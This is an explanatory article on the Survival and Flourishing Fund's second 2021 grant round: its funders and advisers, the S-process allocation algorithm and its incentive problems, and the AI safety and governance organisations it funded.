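# The Survival and Flourishing Fund's second grant round of 2021 (SFF-2021-H2)

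## Who paid, who advised and how large the round was

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grants to groups that work on humanity's long-term prospects. It collects applications, recruits a few advisers to evaluate them, and turns their judgments into recommendations for wealthy donors, who pay the grantees. Its second grant round of 2021 (SFF-2021-H2) had six advisers and three donors. SFF recommended grants totalling $9,609,000 to 17 organisations. Much of the money was for work on the safety and governance of artificial intelligence, and the rest was for other grant-making funds, community infrastructure, disaster preparedness and science.

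The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls itself a "virtual fund" on its home page because it runs the evaluation while most of the money stays with the donors until the end. It has also had some money of its own. In 2019 the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that supports university researchers, gave it about $2 million, which came from donations by the Estonian programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, co-founded BERI and established SFF with Tallinn's support. SFF was still small in 2021. On its application form, *SFF org funding application for 2021-H2* (2021), it warned of slow replies because volunteers ran the fund.

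An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Common examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI that escapes human control. Many people who work on such risks belong to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good and has its own organisations and funds. SFF has no formal tie to EA, but the two overlap heavily. Four of the round's grants, worth $3,592,000 or 37% of the total, were to pass through the Centre for Effective Altruism or its American arm.

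SFF could not easily pay a project that was not a charity, so an applicant needed 501(c)(3) status (the American tax category for charities), a foreign equivalent, or a host that had one of these. SFF calls the organisation that legally receives the grant the "receiving charity". A host administers the money for the project, and the application form included a question on whether the project and its host had already agreed to this. Thirteen of the 17 organisations relied on a host. Lightcone Infrastructure, for instance, was to get its money through the Center for Applied Rationality, so the names of the legal recipients alone don't show where the money was going.

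### From the call to the published list

Applications were due on 23 August 2021, though the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also accepted late ones without promising to read them. In its *SFF-2021-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2021), SFF expected to distribute between $8 million and $12 million at the end of November. It named Tallinn and Jed McCaleb as the two Funders, its term for the people and foundations whose money a round allocates.

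SFF asked applicants for a budget, an organisation chart, an anonymised list of salaries, and the names of other funders that had turned them down. Applicants had to describe their plan for improving humanity's prospects in one to three sentences. They stated a base amount and the smallest grant worth considering, and acknowledged that the offer might differ considerably from the request. They could choose whether to let the advisers publish their scores and written opinions.

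The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) reports the outcome. The S-Process, or "simulation process", computes grant amounts from the advisers' value estimates and the Funders' trust in each adviser. The announcement includes a third Funder, The Casey and Family Foundation, which the call had not mentioned. Similarly, SFF's *SFF-2020-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2020) named only Tallinn as a partner, but that round ended with three sources of money.

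The published amounts are recommendations. SFF wrote that it was listing "most" of them, that more might appear later, and that some grants might never happen if the Funders found them too difficult or slow to complete. SFF's summary of all its rounds, *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, describes $9.609 million as "distributed". The recommended amounts add up to the same figure, to the nearest thousand dollars, so it appears to be the total of the recommendations rather than a separate count of payments.

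### The three Funders

Tallinn gave $8,859,000, or 92% of the total, and contributed to all 17 organisations. He was one of the engineers who built Skype and later invested in technology companies, including the AI developers DeepMind and Anthropic.

McCaleb is a programmer who founded the bitcoin exchange Mt. Gox and co-founded the cryptocurrency networks Ripple and Stellar. His fortune comes largely from cryptocurrency. He gave $250,000 in this round, all of it for the BERI-CHAI Collaboration, through which BERI supports the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Tallinn gave the same project $248,000. BERI, which provided SFF's first money, was therefore also a recipient in this round.

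The Casey and Family Foundation gave the remaining $500,000, all of it to Lightcone Infrastructure, which also received $380,000 from Tallinn. SFF published only this Funder's name, and little else about it is public. It is probably the private foundation described in ProPublica's *Casey & Family Foundation*, a summary of American tax filings, but the match is based mainly on the name. That foundation had four trustees in 2021, held $39.5 million and disbursed $2.7 million. Its assets had grown from $132,000 at the end of 2012 to $42.9 million at the end of 2014. Nearly all the income was recorded as sales of assets, so it is unclear whose fortune it was.

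Grantable's *The Casey & Family Foundation*, a profile compiled by software from the same kind of filings, places the foundation in Boston and lists its main interests as civic engagement, social justice and education, which are an odd fit for Lightcone. The profile also lists a $1 million grant in 2024 to Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors on reducing catastrophic risks. That grant makes the match somewhat more plausible.

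The Survival and Flourishing Fund let all three funders adjust the computed amounts at the end, and they could also make other grants based on what they had learned.

### The six Recommenders

SFF calls its advisers Recommenders. Three of the six agreed to make their names public:

- **Beth Barnes** had done research at OpenAI on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Barnes later founded METR, which measures what AI models can do and how dangerous they might be. METR has since become an SFF grantee.
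- **Oliver Habryka** ran, and still runs, Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the discussion forum LessWrong. He therefore served as a Recommender in a round that recommended $880,000 for his own organisation.
- **Zvi Mowshowitz** was a blogger and former professional player of the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, and in 2021 wrote mostly about the Covid-19 pandemic. Mowshowitz now writes mainly about AI.

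Habryka was the most experienced Recommender of the three. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019) lists him as a Recommender, and he served again in the second half of 2020 and the first half of 2021. The fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists Mowshowitz as one of twelve Recommenders, and he served again in 2025.

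The other three Recommenders of 2021-H2 remain anonymous. SFF allowed participants to publish their own inputs if they respected applicants' privacy and did not identify anyone who had asked for anonymity. It acknowledged that published inputs could help someone work out another participant's, and discouraged people from trying. Outsiders can therefore examine the views of a Recommender who shares them, but cannot check how far the other five agreed.

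### Comparison with other rounds

SFF-2021-H2 was slightly smaller than the round before it. The grants in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) add up to $9,756,000 for 28 organisations. The second round's total was $147,000 (1.5%) lower and was divided among 17 organisations.

The median recommendation per organisation rose from about $199,000 in the first round of 2021 to $500,000 in the second. The increase came more from the middle and bottom of the list than from the top. The number of grants of $1 million or more fell from four to two, while the share of organisations getting less than $200,000 fell from half to five of 17.

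Part of the difference may be that some organisations funded in the first round no longer needed money. The application form required organisations to name a funding period of at least a year, and SFF assumed that those given their full request would not apply again for the same period. The Center for Applied Rationality received the largest grant of the first round, $1,207,000, but none for its own work in the second. Other organisations did return within months. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters went from $175,000 to $979,000, and the Long-Term Future Fund from $675,000 to $1,417,000. Because one round's grants can affect the next round's, it is fairer to compare whole years.

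By that measure SFF expanded quickly. Its first round of 2020 came to $1.82 million, according to the grant list on its home page, and its second to $3.625 million, according to its *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020). The two rounds of 2021 came to about $19.4 million, more than three and a half times the 2020 total of about $5.4 million.

| Round | Tallinn | McCaleb | Third source | Sum of grants |
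|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020-H1 | $920,000 | $250,000 | $650,000 (SFF) | $1,820,000 |
| 2020-H2 | $2,705,000 | $250,000 | $650,000 (SFF) | $3,605,000 |
| 2021-H1 | $9,513,000 | $243,000 | none | $9,756,000 |
| 2021-H2 | $8,859,000 | $250,000 | $500,000 (Casey) | $9,609,000 |

(For 2020-H2 the listed grants fall $20,000 short of SFF's stated total.)

Tallinn's yearly contribution rose about fivefold, from $3.6 million in 2020 to $18.4 million in 2021. McCaleb contributed about a quarter of a million dollars each time. SFF contributed $1.3 million of its own money in 2020 and none in 2021, and the Casey grant replaced less than half of that amount. Tallinn's increase was therefore larger than the increase in the total.

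As the table shows, both rounds of 2020 also had three funding sources, but the third was SFF itself, whereas in late 2021 it was an outside foundation. This change did not make SFF much less dependent on one donor. Tallinn's share was about half in early 2020, 75% in late 2020, 98% in early 2021 and 92% in this round.

By SFF's figures, the two rounds of 2022 totalled $18.1 million, slightly less than in 2021. The total rose to $42.3 million in 2023, although $9.6 million of that came through a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants, whose results Tallinn asked SFF to include. In 2024 it fell to about $24 million, including $4.1 million for a special round on hardware safeguards for AI chips. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) gives an expected total of $34.9 million. About $9.7 million of that was matching pledges, which pay out only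 if the grantee raises money elsewhere, so the figure is not quite comparable with the 2021 totals.

Other funders joined Tallinn in some of these years and not in others. *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) lists him as the only funder. He was the largest of several in SFF's second round of 2023, and again the only one in the main rounds of 2024 and 2025. The call for the 2026 round also named only him, but SFF's published results list Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, beside him on many of the grants. The main round of 2026 came to $63.64 million, more than six times the size of SFF-2021-H2 and far above the $14 million to $28 million that SFF had estimated. If the paired amounts in SFF's grant list follow the order of the names, about $29 million of it came from Moskovitz, and Tallinn's share fell to little more than half, roughly what it was in early 2020.

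## How six people's estimates became grant amounts

Most of the money was Tallinn's, but six other people's estimates largely determined where it went. Under the S-process, each of SFF's advisers describes how useful money would be at each applicant and controls a share of the budget. A program then spends the shares on their behalf, without a vote or an agreed list. Most of what is public about the meetings and the incentives comes from a long account Mowshowitz wrote after the round, so it is one participant's view.

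### From applications to locked estimates

According to Mowshowitz, Tallinn first asked people he thought would make good Recommenders whether they were willing. He then chose six, partly at random and partly by rules of thumb that favoured a variety of outlooks and a mix of newcomers and people who had served before.

The six looked through the applications and declared their conflicts of interest, then voted on each conflict at the first meeting. They also discussed the goal, which was long-term survival and flourishing as the Funders, mainly Tallinn, would understand it. Each Recommender had to decide how much to follow their own judgment and how much to guess at Tallinn's.

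Each of them then entered three numbers for every applicant:

- the value of the first dollar it received;
- the last useful dollar, meaning the amount beyond which more money would do no good;
- the curvature of the line between those two points.

Together these numbers define a marginal value function, which shows how much good the next dollar to an applicant would do, depending on how much that applicant has already been allocated. The list also included a virtual applicant called "hold", which stood for keeping money for later rounds.

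At the second and third meetings, and at an optional one in between, the Recommenders discussed the applicants that seemed most worth the time. The software helped by showing where their estimates differed. Between meetings they questioned applicants and revised their numbers, focusing more and more on changes that could still affect a grant. The inputs became final late in the third meeting.

The Funders also filled in curves, but they used them to rate the Recommenders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says it calls this a "simulation process" because participants can use these curves to try out many ways of delegating the budget.

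Mowshowitz reported that the Recommender who directed the most money directed about twice as much as the one who directed the least. If the six Recommenders divided the $9.6 million with that ratio between the largest and smallest shares, the smallest was roughly $0.9 million to $1.4 million and the largest roughly $1.7 million to $2.7 million. The ratio was about three to one when money returned to hold is included, which suggests that the Recommenders with the largest budgets also left the most unspent.

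### The algorithm and a worked example

Once each Recommender had a budget, the program cycled through the six, allocating $1,000 at a time. Each time, it chose the applicant for which that Recommender saw the most value in the next dollar, given what all six had already allocated. If the Recommender valued the "hold" option most, the Funders kept the money. Allocating $9,609,000 this way takes about 9,600 turns.

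Unless a Recommender changed the curvature, value fell in a straight line:

v(x) = v₀(1 − x/m)

Here x is the money the applicant has so far, v₀ is the value of its first dollar, and m is the amount beyond which more money isn't useful.

Suppose Recommenders A and B have $200,000 each and there are two applicants, P and Q, which receive x and y dollars respectively. A rates P at 10(1 − x/400K), Q at 0 and hold at a constant 2. B thinks P can use only half as much money and rates it at 6(1 − x/200K). B rates Q at 4(1 − y/200K) and hold at a constant 1.

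A and B both start by funding P. When P has received about $67,000, half from each, B's rating of P's next dollar has fallen to 4, the same as B's rating of Q's first dollar. B then funds Q until B's rating of Q's next dollar falls to 1, which happens when Q has $150,000, and keeps the remaining $17,000. A gives everything to P and still rates P's next dollar at about 4.2 when the money runs out.

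The table compares this result with what each would do alone with the whole $400,000.

| Who decides | P | Q | Held |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B in turn | $233,000 | $150,000 | $17,000 |
| A alone | $320,000 | $0 | $80,000 |
| B alone | $167,000 | $150,000 | $83,000 |

P gets $233,000, although B thinks it can use no more than $200,000. Most of the money comes from A's enthusiasm, and B's agreement adds only $33,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says the design is meant to favour projects that at least one Recommender is excited to fund over projects that every Recommender is excited to fund. It warns that the resulting list does not represent the group's average opinion.

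Only the ratios between A's own entries matter, so the grants would stay the same if A multiplied every entry by a hundred. The program never compares A's numbers with B's. SFF's list gives only the final figures, after the Funders' adjustments.

### Why it paid to ask for more

With straight-line curves, a Recommender with enough money funds an applicant up to m(1 − h/v₀), where m is the most money the applicant can usefully spend, v₀ is the value of the first dollar, and h is the value of hold. If hold is worth half as much as the first dollar, the applicant gets half of m. An applicant that can use $1 million then gets $500,000, and one that can use $100,000 gets $50,000, even if the first dollar does equal good at both.

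Mowshowitz therefore told future applicants to ask for a lot of money and have a credible plan for spending it. His example was a group that can use $200,000 and has no ambitions beyond that. If a Recommender enters $200,000 as the last useful dollar, the group will get less. If the group finds a use for another $200,000, even just not having to raise money next year, the Recommender can enter $400,000 and the group will probably get at least the $200,000 it needs.

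Recommenders could partly correct for this bias by changing the curvature setting. A curve such as v₀(1 − (x/m)⁴) stays high for longer and then drops steeply, so the applicant with room for $100,000 would get $84,000 instead of $50,000. Mowshowitz thought such extreme settings were a hack, and rather dishonest if the entries were supposed to be real estimates. He also thought the Recommenders did not come close to correcting fully for the bias. He regretted not giving more to the Topos Institute, a mathematical research group, and blamed the default curves and the institute's reasonable request.

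SFF planned to let Recommenders enter any decreasing curve. This would suit an organisation with good uses for a first sum and only optional uses for the rest, but an applicant's request could still influence a Recommender's estimate of how much the applicant could use.

Mowshowitz also worried that an organisation that had argued it could spend a grant would then be under pressure to do so, because unspent money would weaken its next application. The Recommenders told a few grantees not to feel obliged to spend soon, but he did not know whether this would help.

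### Incentives for the Recommenders

The turn-taking also gives Recommenders a reason to hide which organisations they like. In the example, B could rate P at zero and rely on A to fund it. P would then get $200,000, which is all B thinks P can use, and Q would still get $150,000. B would have $50,000 left to hold instead of $17,000. Mowshowitz described the same temptation in the real round, where several people often wanted to fund the same organisation and whoever paid for it had less left for their other favourites.

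He said he had tried to enter honest numbers and believed the others had too. They also had a selfish reason to cooperate, since the Funders could cut the budget of anyone who didn't and decline to invite them back.

Mowshowitz argued that the true value of a dollar should differ between applicants by factors of ten or more, but nobody entered differences that large, not even Recommenders who answered honestly. The figures worked more like a ranking, so they are weak evidence of how much better a Recommender thought one grantee was than another.

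### Harmful projects and the end of the veto

The lowest rating a Recommender could give was zero, so a project they thought harmful got the same rating as one they thought useless. If B thought P was harmful, P would still get $200,000 from A. Mowshowitz connected this with the "unilateralist's curse", the problem that when several people can each take an action alone, the one most optimistic about it decides for everyone.

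He proposed letting Recommenders enter negative numbers visible to the others, who could each decide how much weight to give the warning. He also suggested first funding the organisations that most Recommenders would support if they controlled the whole budget, which would remove the temptation to leave a popular grant for somebody else to fund. But he admitted that every mathematical method he had tried for combining opinions also created bad strategic incentives.

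Discussion provided some protection against harmful grants. Several organisations that Recommenders at first wanted to fund received nothing after others called them harmful. Mowshowitz also mentioned an "ultimatum" for extreme cases, but was unsure whether it would have had any force.

Recommenders originally had a veto too. In the first round of 2021, the Survival and Flourishing Fund explained, any one of them could stop the group from officially endorsing a grant. The Funders could still pay it, but it would not appear on the round's list. That list may therefore be incomplete, and counting any missing grants would make the second round's total look even smaller by comparison.

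In the second round the Recommenders unanimously gave up their right to veto grants. Mowshowitz had realised that if he had a veto and did not use it, people would take his silence as approval. He would have felt obliged to veto the grant to the AI Objectives Institute, and grants to two other organisations if they had not narrowly missed out. Without a veto, the group could publish grants that some members opposed.

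SFF's announcements of the two rounds describe the algorithm in almost the same words, but only the first includes a warning about vetoed grants. The second still refers to "endorsed recommendations", although a recommendation could now be on the list even if one or more of the six objected to it.

### Little time and plenty of money

Mowshowitz reported four meetings, each lasting hours, plus time spent reading, doing research and talking to applicants. Even so, usually only one person investigated an organisation, for only a few hours, and many applicants weren't investigated at all. He wrote that some six- and seven-figure grants had "remarkably little backing those decisions up".

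Recommenders fell back on the impressions they already had. An applicant did better if a Recommender knew its staff, or knew someone trustworthy who did. Connections to EA also helped, and people who had them were more likely to have heard of the fund. According to Mowshowitz, even a vague doubt about an organisation's competence could seriously hurt its chances. One supporter was enough for the algorithm to fund an organisation, but a doubt raised in a meeting could discourage all the potential supporters before they finalised their numbers.

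His remedy was to hire assistants who would look into every applicant before the Recommenders started, then answer questions and check facts. He saw a risk that this would favour whatever assistants find easy to assess. Hiring them would also make such rounds more expensive. In *I'm interested to know why we haven't seen Lightspeed Grants again?*, the chief executive of Lightcone Infrastructure, which ran the later Lightspeed Grants programme, reported honoraria of $20,000 for five evaluators and about eight months of staff time.

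However, the round had money to spare. Mowshowitz wrote that any one of the six, given the whole budget, would have returned a substantial part of it. Together they spent nearly everything, because each found different things worth funding. The same happens with A and B. Each would hold back about $80,000 if deciding alone, but together they hold back only $17,000.

Because of the surplus, the test for applicants was mostly pass or fail. An organisation had to be a better use of the money than keeping it, but didn't have to beat its rivals. The size of its grant then depended heavily on how much money it could absorb. Mowshowitz thought the surplus came mainly from the wealth that early investors in cryptocurrency had made. He found the pool of applicants weak enough that he looked for more, and one he brought in, Emergent Ventures India, received a grant.

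He thought the surplus applied only to existing charities in familiar EA categories, and that a donor willing to buy companies and run them for the public good could put far more money to good use.

By 2025 SFF was looking for extra donors, so it reran the calculation with an extra $5 million and with an extra $15 million. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists the organisations that would benefit. METR, the group Barnes founded, would have received a further $220,000 in the first case and $1.21 million in the second.

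### Conflicts of interest

A Recommender with a conflict of interest could not fund the organisation, and could join the discussion about it only to answer questions. Mowshowitz thought the rule mattered less than it might seem, since any of the other five Recommenders could still fund it.

He was recused from two applicants, Lightcone Infrastructure and the Median Foundation. He wrote often on LessWrong, which Lightcone runs, and had a close friend on its team. At first he doubted the Lightcone recusal was necessary, but he came to agree with it. He believed it had cost Lightcone a decent amount of money.

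Habryka had closer ties to the grantees. He ran Lightcone and was a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, which received the largest grant of the round. If the group voted that these ties were conflicts, the rule barred him from funding either organisation. Neither SFF's announcement nor Mowshowitz's account records such a vote or a recusal, so it is unclear how the group handled his ties.

### What SFF changed later

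In the first half of 2022, SFF adopted another way to show disagreement. Its *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* includes grants that some Recommenders wished to "publicly disendorse". In 2024, SFF marked such grants with one asterisk for each objector. The Charter Cities Institute had two asterisks that year and was still recommended for $119,000. Unlike the veto, disendorsement lets readers see that someone objected, but it doesn't stop the grant.

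In the 2024 round, SFF also gave some weight to agreement by adding a "synthetic mean Recommender", a simulated participant whose curves are the average of everyone else's. If such a participant controlled the whole $400,000 in the example, P would get $280,000 and Q, which only B likes, would get $50,000 instead of $150,000. Three organisations, including The Future Society with $97,000, got money from the synthetic Recommender and none from the human ones.

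A simple average gives more influence to anyone who enters larger numbers, as A does. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund weighted the average to give each person equal influence. The synthetic Recommender accounted for about 9% of the money recommended in 2024 and 10% in 2025, so most of it still depended on individual Recommenders' enthusiasm.

SFF also divided the 2024 round into a main track with six Recommenders and two smaller tracks, one on fairness and one on freedom, with three each. Mowshowitz served on the freedom track, whose aim is to find ways to prevent AI from concentrating authority.

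Under its 2026 rules, the Survival and Flourishing Fund guarantees consideration only to applicants that have already received a "Speculation Grant", an early payment approved by someone whom Tallinn or an SFF adviser has chosen. A Recommender can add other applications, but rarely does. Somebody therefore examines most applications before the Recommenders do, as Mowshowitz had wanted, but applicants also have one more person to convince.

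In 2026 Habryka's organisation set out plans for its own funding platform in *Lightcone Commons*. Funders and evaluators would each enter the order in which they would ideally give money away. When several of them wanted to fund the same project, they would split its cost in proportion to how much each was giving. This seems intended to address who pays for a popular grant, although a participant could still hide an interest in it. Evaluators would receive 2% of the money they directed, and the platform would charge another 3%.

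Commenters on *Lightcone Commons* discussed how the platform differs from SFF. One, speaking for SFF, disputed the suggestion that its Recommenders must follow a set rubric. To evaluate a proposal, Recommenders need to enter a marginal value function and write some kind of note.

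## The grants for AI safety and AI governance

Nine of the 17 organisations worked mainly on AI safety or AI governance, which is the study of how governments, companies and other institutions should manage AI. Their grants totalled $4,031,000, or 42% of the round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund does not sort its grants by subject, so this grouping is an interpretation.

| Organisation | Recommended | Legal recipient | Latest SFF grant |
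|---|---|---|---|
| Center on Long-Term Risk | $1,218,000 | Effective Altruism Foundation | 2026 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $591,000 | Centre for Effective Altruism | 2026 |
| Ought | $542,000 | Ought | 2023 |
| BERI-CHAI Collaboration | $498,000 | BERI | 2023 |
| AI Objectives Institute | $485,000 | Foresight Institute | 2026 |
| Topos Institute | $450,000 | Topos Institute | 2026 |
| AI Safety Camp | $130,000 | Rethink Charity | 2026 |
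| Modeling Cooperation | $83,000 | Convergence Analysis | 2026 |
| Research on AI and International Relations | $34,000 | Convergence Analysis | 2021 |

The 42% share is a minimum, because some of the money for regranting also went to AI safety. Counting the whole grant to the Long-Term Future Fund would raise it to 57%, but that fund also supports other work. All nine grants were for "general support", so the organisations could spend the money on any of their work.

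Mowshowitz considered AI by far the most important cause and was confident that Tallinn did too, but the applications disappointed him. He thought a funder like SFF sees a poor selection of applications because somebody is usually already doing and funding the obviously good work. He also thought that as AI safety became an established field, researchers drifted towards problems that were easy to publish on. Most of the proposals he saw were, at best, plans to look for something that might work. He discussed five of the nine grantees by name and said nothing identifiable about the other four.

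### The Center on Long-Term Risk

The largest AI grant went to the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), whose central concern made Mowshowitz uneasy. CLR studies s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has happened on Earth. An s-risk need not involve extinction. A future full of intelligent beings could be worse than an empty one if enough of them were suffering.

Much of CLR's research around 2021 was about conflict between advanced AI systems. Two powerful systems with different goals might threaten each other to get their way. If each has committed to not backing down, one may carry out its threat, even though both would have preferred a deal. CLR hoped to find out when bargaining fails like this and how developers could build systems that avoid it. This problem is different from making one AI system obey its owner, since two perfectly obedient systems could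 still enter a destructive conflict on their owners' behalf.

Mowshowitz calls the applicant "CLTR@EAF" in his account, where EAF is the host, the Effective Altruism Foundation. "CLTR" is easy to misread because it usually stands for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy organisation that received $885,000 in the same round under the name Alpenglow.

He liked the details of CLR's work better than most of what he read, but he had reservations about the effect of spreading the idea of s-risks. He wrote that he worried more about people's concern with s-risks than about the s-risks themselves, and declined to argue the point. He did mention s-risks alongside negative utilitarianism, the view that reducing suffering matters more than creating happiness or, in its strict form, that only reducing suffering matters. He probably feared that someone who takes both ideas seriously could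 decide that humanity's survival is undesirable, or even work against it.

Mowshowitz came to support a grant because CLR answered his questions well and had what he called a reasonable plan for limiting this danger, though he didn't describe the plan. It is unclear how much of the $1,218,000 came from his share of the budget, since one enthusiastic Recommender was enough to fund an organisation.

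CLR had not appeared in any earlier round. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant list, it received $1,327,000 in the first half of 2023, then $200,000 in 2025 and $362,000 in 2026. The 2025 and 2026 amounts are each less than a third of the 2021 level.

### Ought and the GPT-3 research assistant

Ought was a non-profit that built a research assistant on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The assistant could suggest questions, classify data and extract information from papers. Mowshowitz placed Ought among the projects for improving science rather than those for AI safety, and his first instinct was that it would do harm.

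He thought GPT-3 worked by memorising a great many shallow patterns and did nothing that deserved to be called thinking, so he argued that a tool built on it would speed up the routine parts of research but not the hard part. That would help people who wanted to turn out papers, or to keep putting more computing power into the same kinds of AI system, much more than it would help people trying to find something new.

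He also worried that if software evaluated papers, scientists would start writing papers to suit the software, and that if researchers came to depend on an assistant whose workings nobody understood, its mistakes would be very hard to find and fix.

The Recommenders had agreed to treat scientific progress as good in general, with some discount for the risks, but to treat anything that particularly sped up the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as bad. So the disagreement over Ought was largely about whose work the assistant would speed up. Mowshowitz, who didn't know Ought's staff at all, said that much of the support for Ought came from people who did know them and trusted them to watch for harmful effects.

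The case for Ought as an alignment project depends on an idea from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. People may be unable to judge whether an advanced AI system's answer to a very hard question is right. But if the system splits the question into small enough pieces, a person can check each piece. To find out whether a drug works, for instance, someone could ask separately which trials exist, whether each was sound, and how to weigh them against each other. Christiano hypothesized that people could divide even very large tasks into pieces that someone could do in a limited time, such as an hour.

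The AI researcher Jessica Taylor told Mowshowitz that Ought was trying to make this hypothesis testable. It was building tools to help people divide a problem into pieces and examining whether machine learning models could do those pieces, partly by predicting what a person would approve of. On this view, the research assistant was an alignment experiment as well as a product.

Mowshowitz restated the theory as dividing a task, solving each part, and making sure that each part is aligned, in which case the whole task might be aligned too. He half accepted this and half suspected that it was a fundamental confusion. The inference from aligned parts to an aligned whole is the weak point, because harmless answers can still add up to a harmful plan, and some problems may require one mind to hold all the parts together. Ought's experiments could show which tasks people can divide, but a tool for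 reading papers is a fairly easy test of a method meant for systems more capable than their users.

In the end he judged the grant slightly positive in expectation and stopped trying to dissuade the others, but he wasn't keen enough to fund it himself. He admitted he was still confused about what Ought was doing.

His main objection depended on GPT-3's limits, and language models have changed enormously since. In GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), Ben Garfinkel, the director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes experienced software engineers handing more and more of their work to AI. An assistant that can do the difficult parts of research no longer favours shallow work in the way Mowshowitz feared. But it can speed up AI development far more than GPT-3 could, which makes the Recommenders' other concern more serious.

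Ought received another $358,000 from SFF in the first half of 2023 and nothing since. In 2023 its research assistant, Elicit, became a separate public benefit corporation, a company committed to a social purpose as well as profit. Mowshowitz had asked in 2021 why Ought was a non-profit at all, and Ought answered that this helped it avoid bad incentives.

### Berkeley and the Topos Institute

The grant for the BERI-CHAI Collaboration caused much less argument. Mowshowitz thought it clearly worthwhile and wrote one sentence about it. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, works on machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from how people behave. Unlike a machine that is certain of its goal, such a machine has a reason to let someone switch it off, because the attempt is evidence that it is doing something wrong. BERI provided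 practical help, since a charity can hire an engineer or buy equipment for a research group faster than a large university can.

SFF had already listed grants of $779,000 for CHAI in late 2020 and $898,000 in early 2021 for work there by Andrew Critch, who co-founded SFF. CHAI's collaboration with BERI received $168,000 in the second half of 2022 and $631,000 in the first half of 2023. The collaboration does not appear in SFF's later lists of grants, though BERI does.

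Of all the applicants, Mowshowitz was happiest to fund the Topos Institute. It applies category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures fit together, to the design of complex systems. The hope was that a better mathematical account of how parts combine would let people build systems, including AI systems, whose overall behaviour they could understand. This is a long route to lower risk, because the mathematics has to work, it has to apply to the kinds of AI that companies build, and the companies have to use it.

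Mowshowitz did not agree with all of the institute's approach, and its researchers did not worry about AGI the way he or Tallinn did. He supported them anyway because they were strong mathematicians who had chosen hard problems they thought mattered most. Everyone he asked confirmed this. So few applicants were trying anything that might solve the problem that he wanted as many serious attempts as possible, including ones he would have designed differently.

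Topos had applied late, so the Recommenders could have ignored it. It got $450,000, less than Mowshowitz later wished. SFF then recommended $397,000 for Topos in the first half of 2022 and $653,000 in the second, together more than twice the 2021 grant.

The institute has received money in every main SFF round since, although the amount fell to $4,000 in late 2023. In 2024 it also received $400,000 through SFF's Initiative Committee, a separate channel for grants, including $300,000 to develop its modelling software, CatColab. In the 2026 round it received $225,000 and a matching pledge of $418,000. Mowshowitz's enthusiasm was therefore not limited to one panel, but continued funding is weak evidence that the mathematics has made AI safer.

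### The dispute over the AI Objectives Institute

The only grantee that struck Mowshowitz as actively harmful was the AI Objectives Institute, a new organisation that Peter Eckersley had co-founded. Eckersley had been chief computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and then director of research at the Partnership on AI. *Peter Eckersley's homepage* describes the institute as working on "artificial intelligence and transformations of capitalism".

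The institute wanted to study AI systems and markets as the same kind of problem, and to use what it learned about one to improve the other. An AI system pursues the objective its designers give it, and does damage if they leave out something important. A market rewards whatever people will pay for, and can likewise do damage when prices leave out something important, such as the harm from pollution.

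Mowshowitz accepted that some of its research, on getting AI systems to do what people actually want, was worthwhile. But he read its public material as a plan to bring AI under democratic control and then use it to impose a political programme. He objected to that programme, and he thought nobody should try to impose any programme this way. He thought that if advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, a struggle over who controls it wastes attention and makes the race for it worse. Some other Recommenders had a milder concern, that a political project would damage AI safety's reputation.

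Eckersley, writing on LessWrong as pde, replied that the institute had probably explained itself badly. He wrote that it was trying hard not to have a political agenda of its own and wanted advice from people with different politics. He offered to talk. Mowshowitz agreed to a call but said that if the institute had no agenda, its communications were highly misleading.

In a second comment, pde conceded that the institute had overemphasised one part of its thinking. Seeing bad market outcomes as missing pieces of an objective meant asking carefully whether and how to add the missing incentives, not dismantling markets. He also said the institute had underemphasised the opposite danger, that taxes, subsidies, regulation or product labels can backfire. One reason is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being useful once people aim at it. AI systems fail in a similar way when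 they score well on the stated objective but miss the intended one.

He suggested that the left and the right disagree partly because they start from different estimates of how often markets and governments fail. The institute wanted to reduce both kinds of failure.

This is a better answer to the charge that the institute wanted to abolish capitalism than to the charge that it was political, because deciding which incentives are "missing" from a market requires a view about what the economy ought to produce. Another commenter criticized the analogy itself, arguing that a market has no source code in which somebody can set an objective. It consists of people trading for their own reasons, and it fails when their separate choices leave everyone worse off than they could have been. The same commenter pointed out that economists already have a large literature on market and government failures,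 and asked how the institute's work would relate to it. Eckersley does not seem to have replied there.

Eckersley died in September 2022, and the entrepreneur Deger Turan took over the institute. *AI Objectives Institute looks to course correct AI development* (2023), a short notice from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the institute wanted to steer AI away from destructive forces such as the climate crisis, income inequality and nationalism.

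The AI Objectives Institute's later work looks less like a political programme. The Future of Life Institute's grant page *AI Objectives Institute* (2023) lists $500,000 for two projects, Moral Mirror and Talk to the City. Talk to the City is software that sorts and summarises the opinions of large numbers of people. Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, so the grant was not a fully independent endorsement. *Introducing the AI Objectives Institute's Research* presents the institute's strategy as differential technological development, which means advancing protective technologies faster than dangerous ones. The institute planned to look for AI methods that are easier to align and govern, and to try out new kinds of institution.

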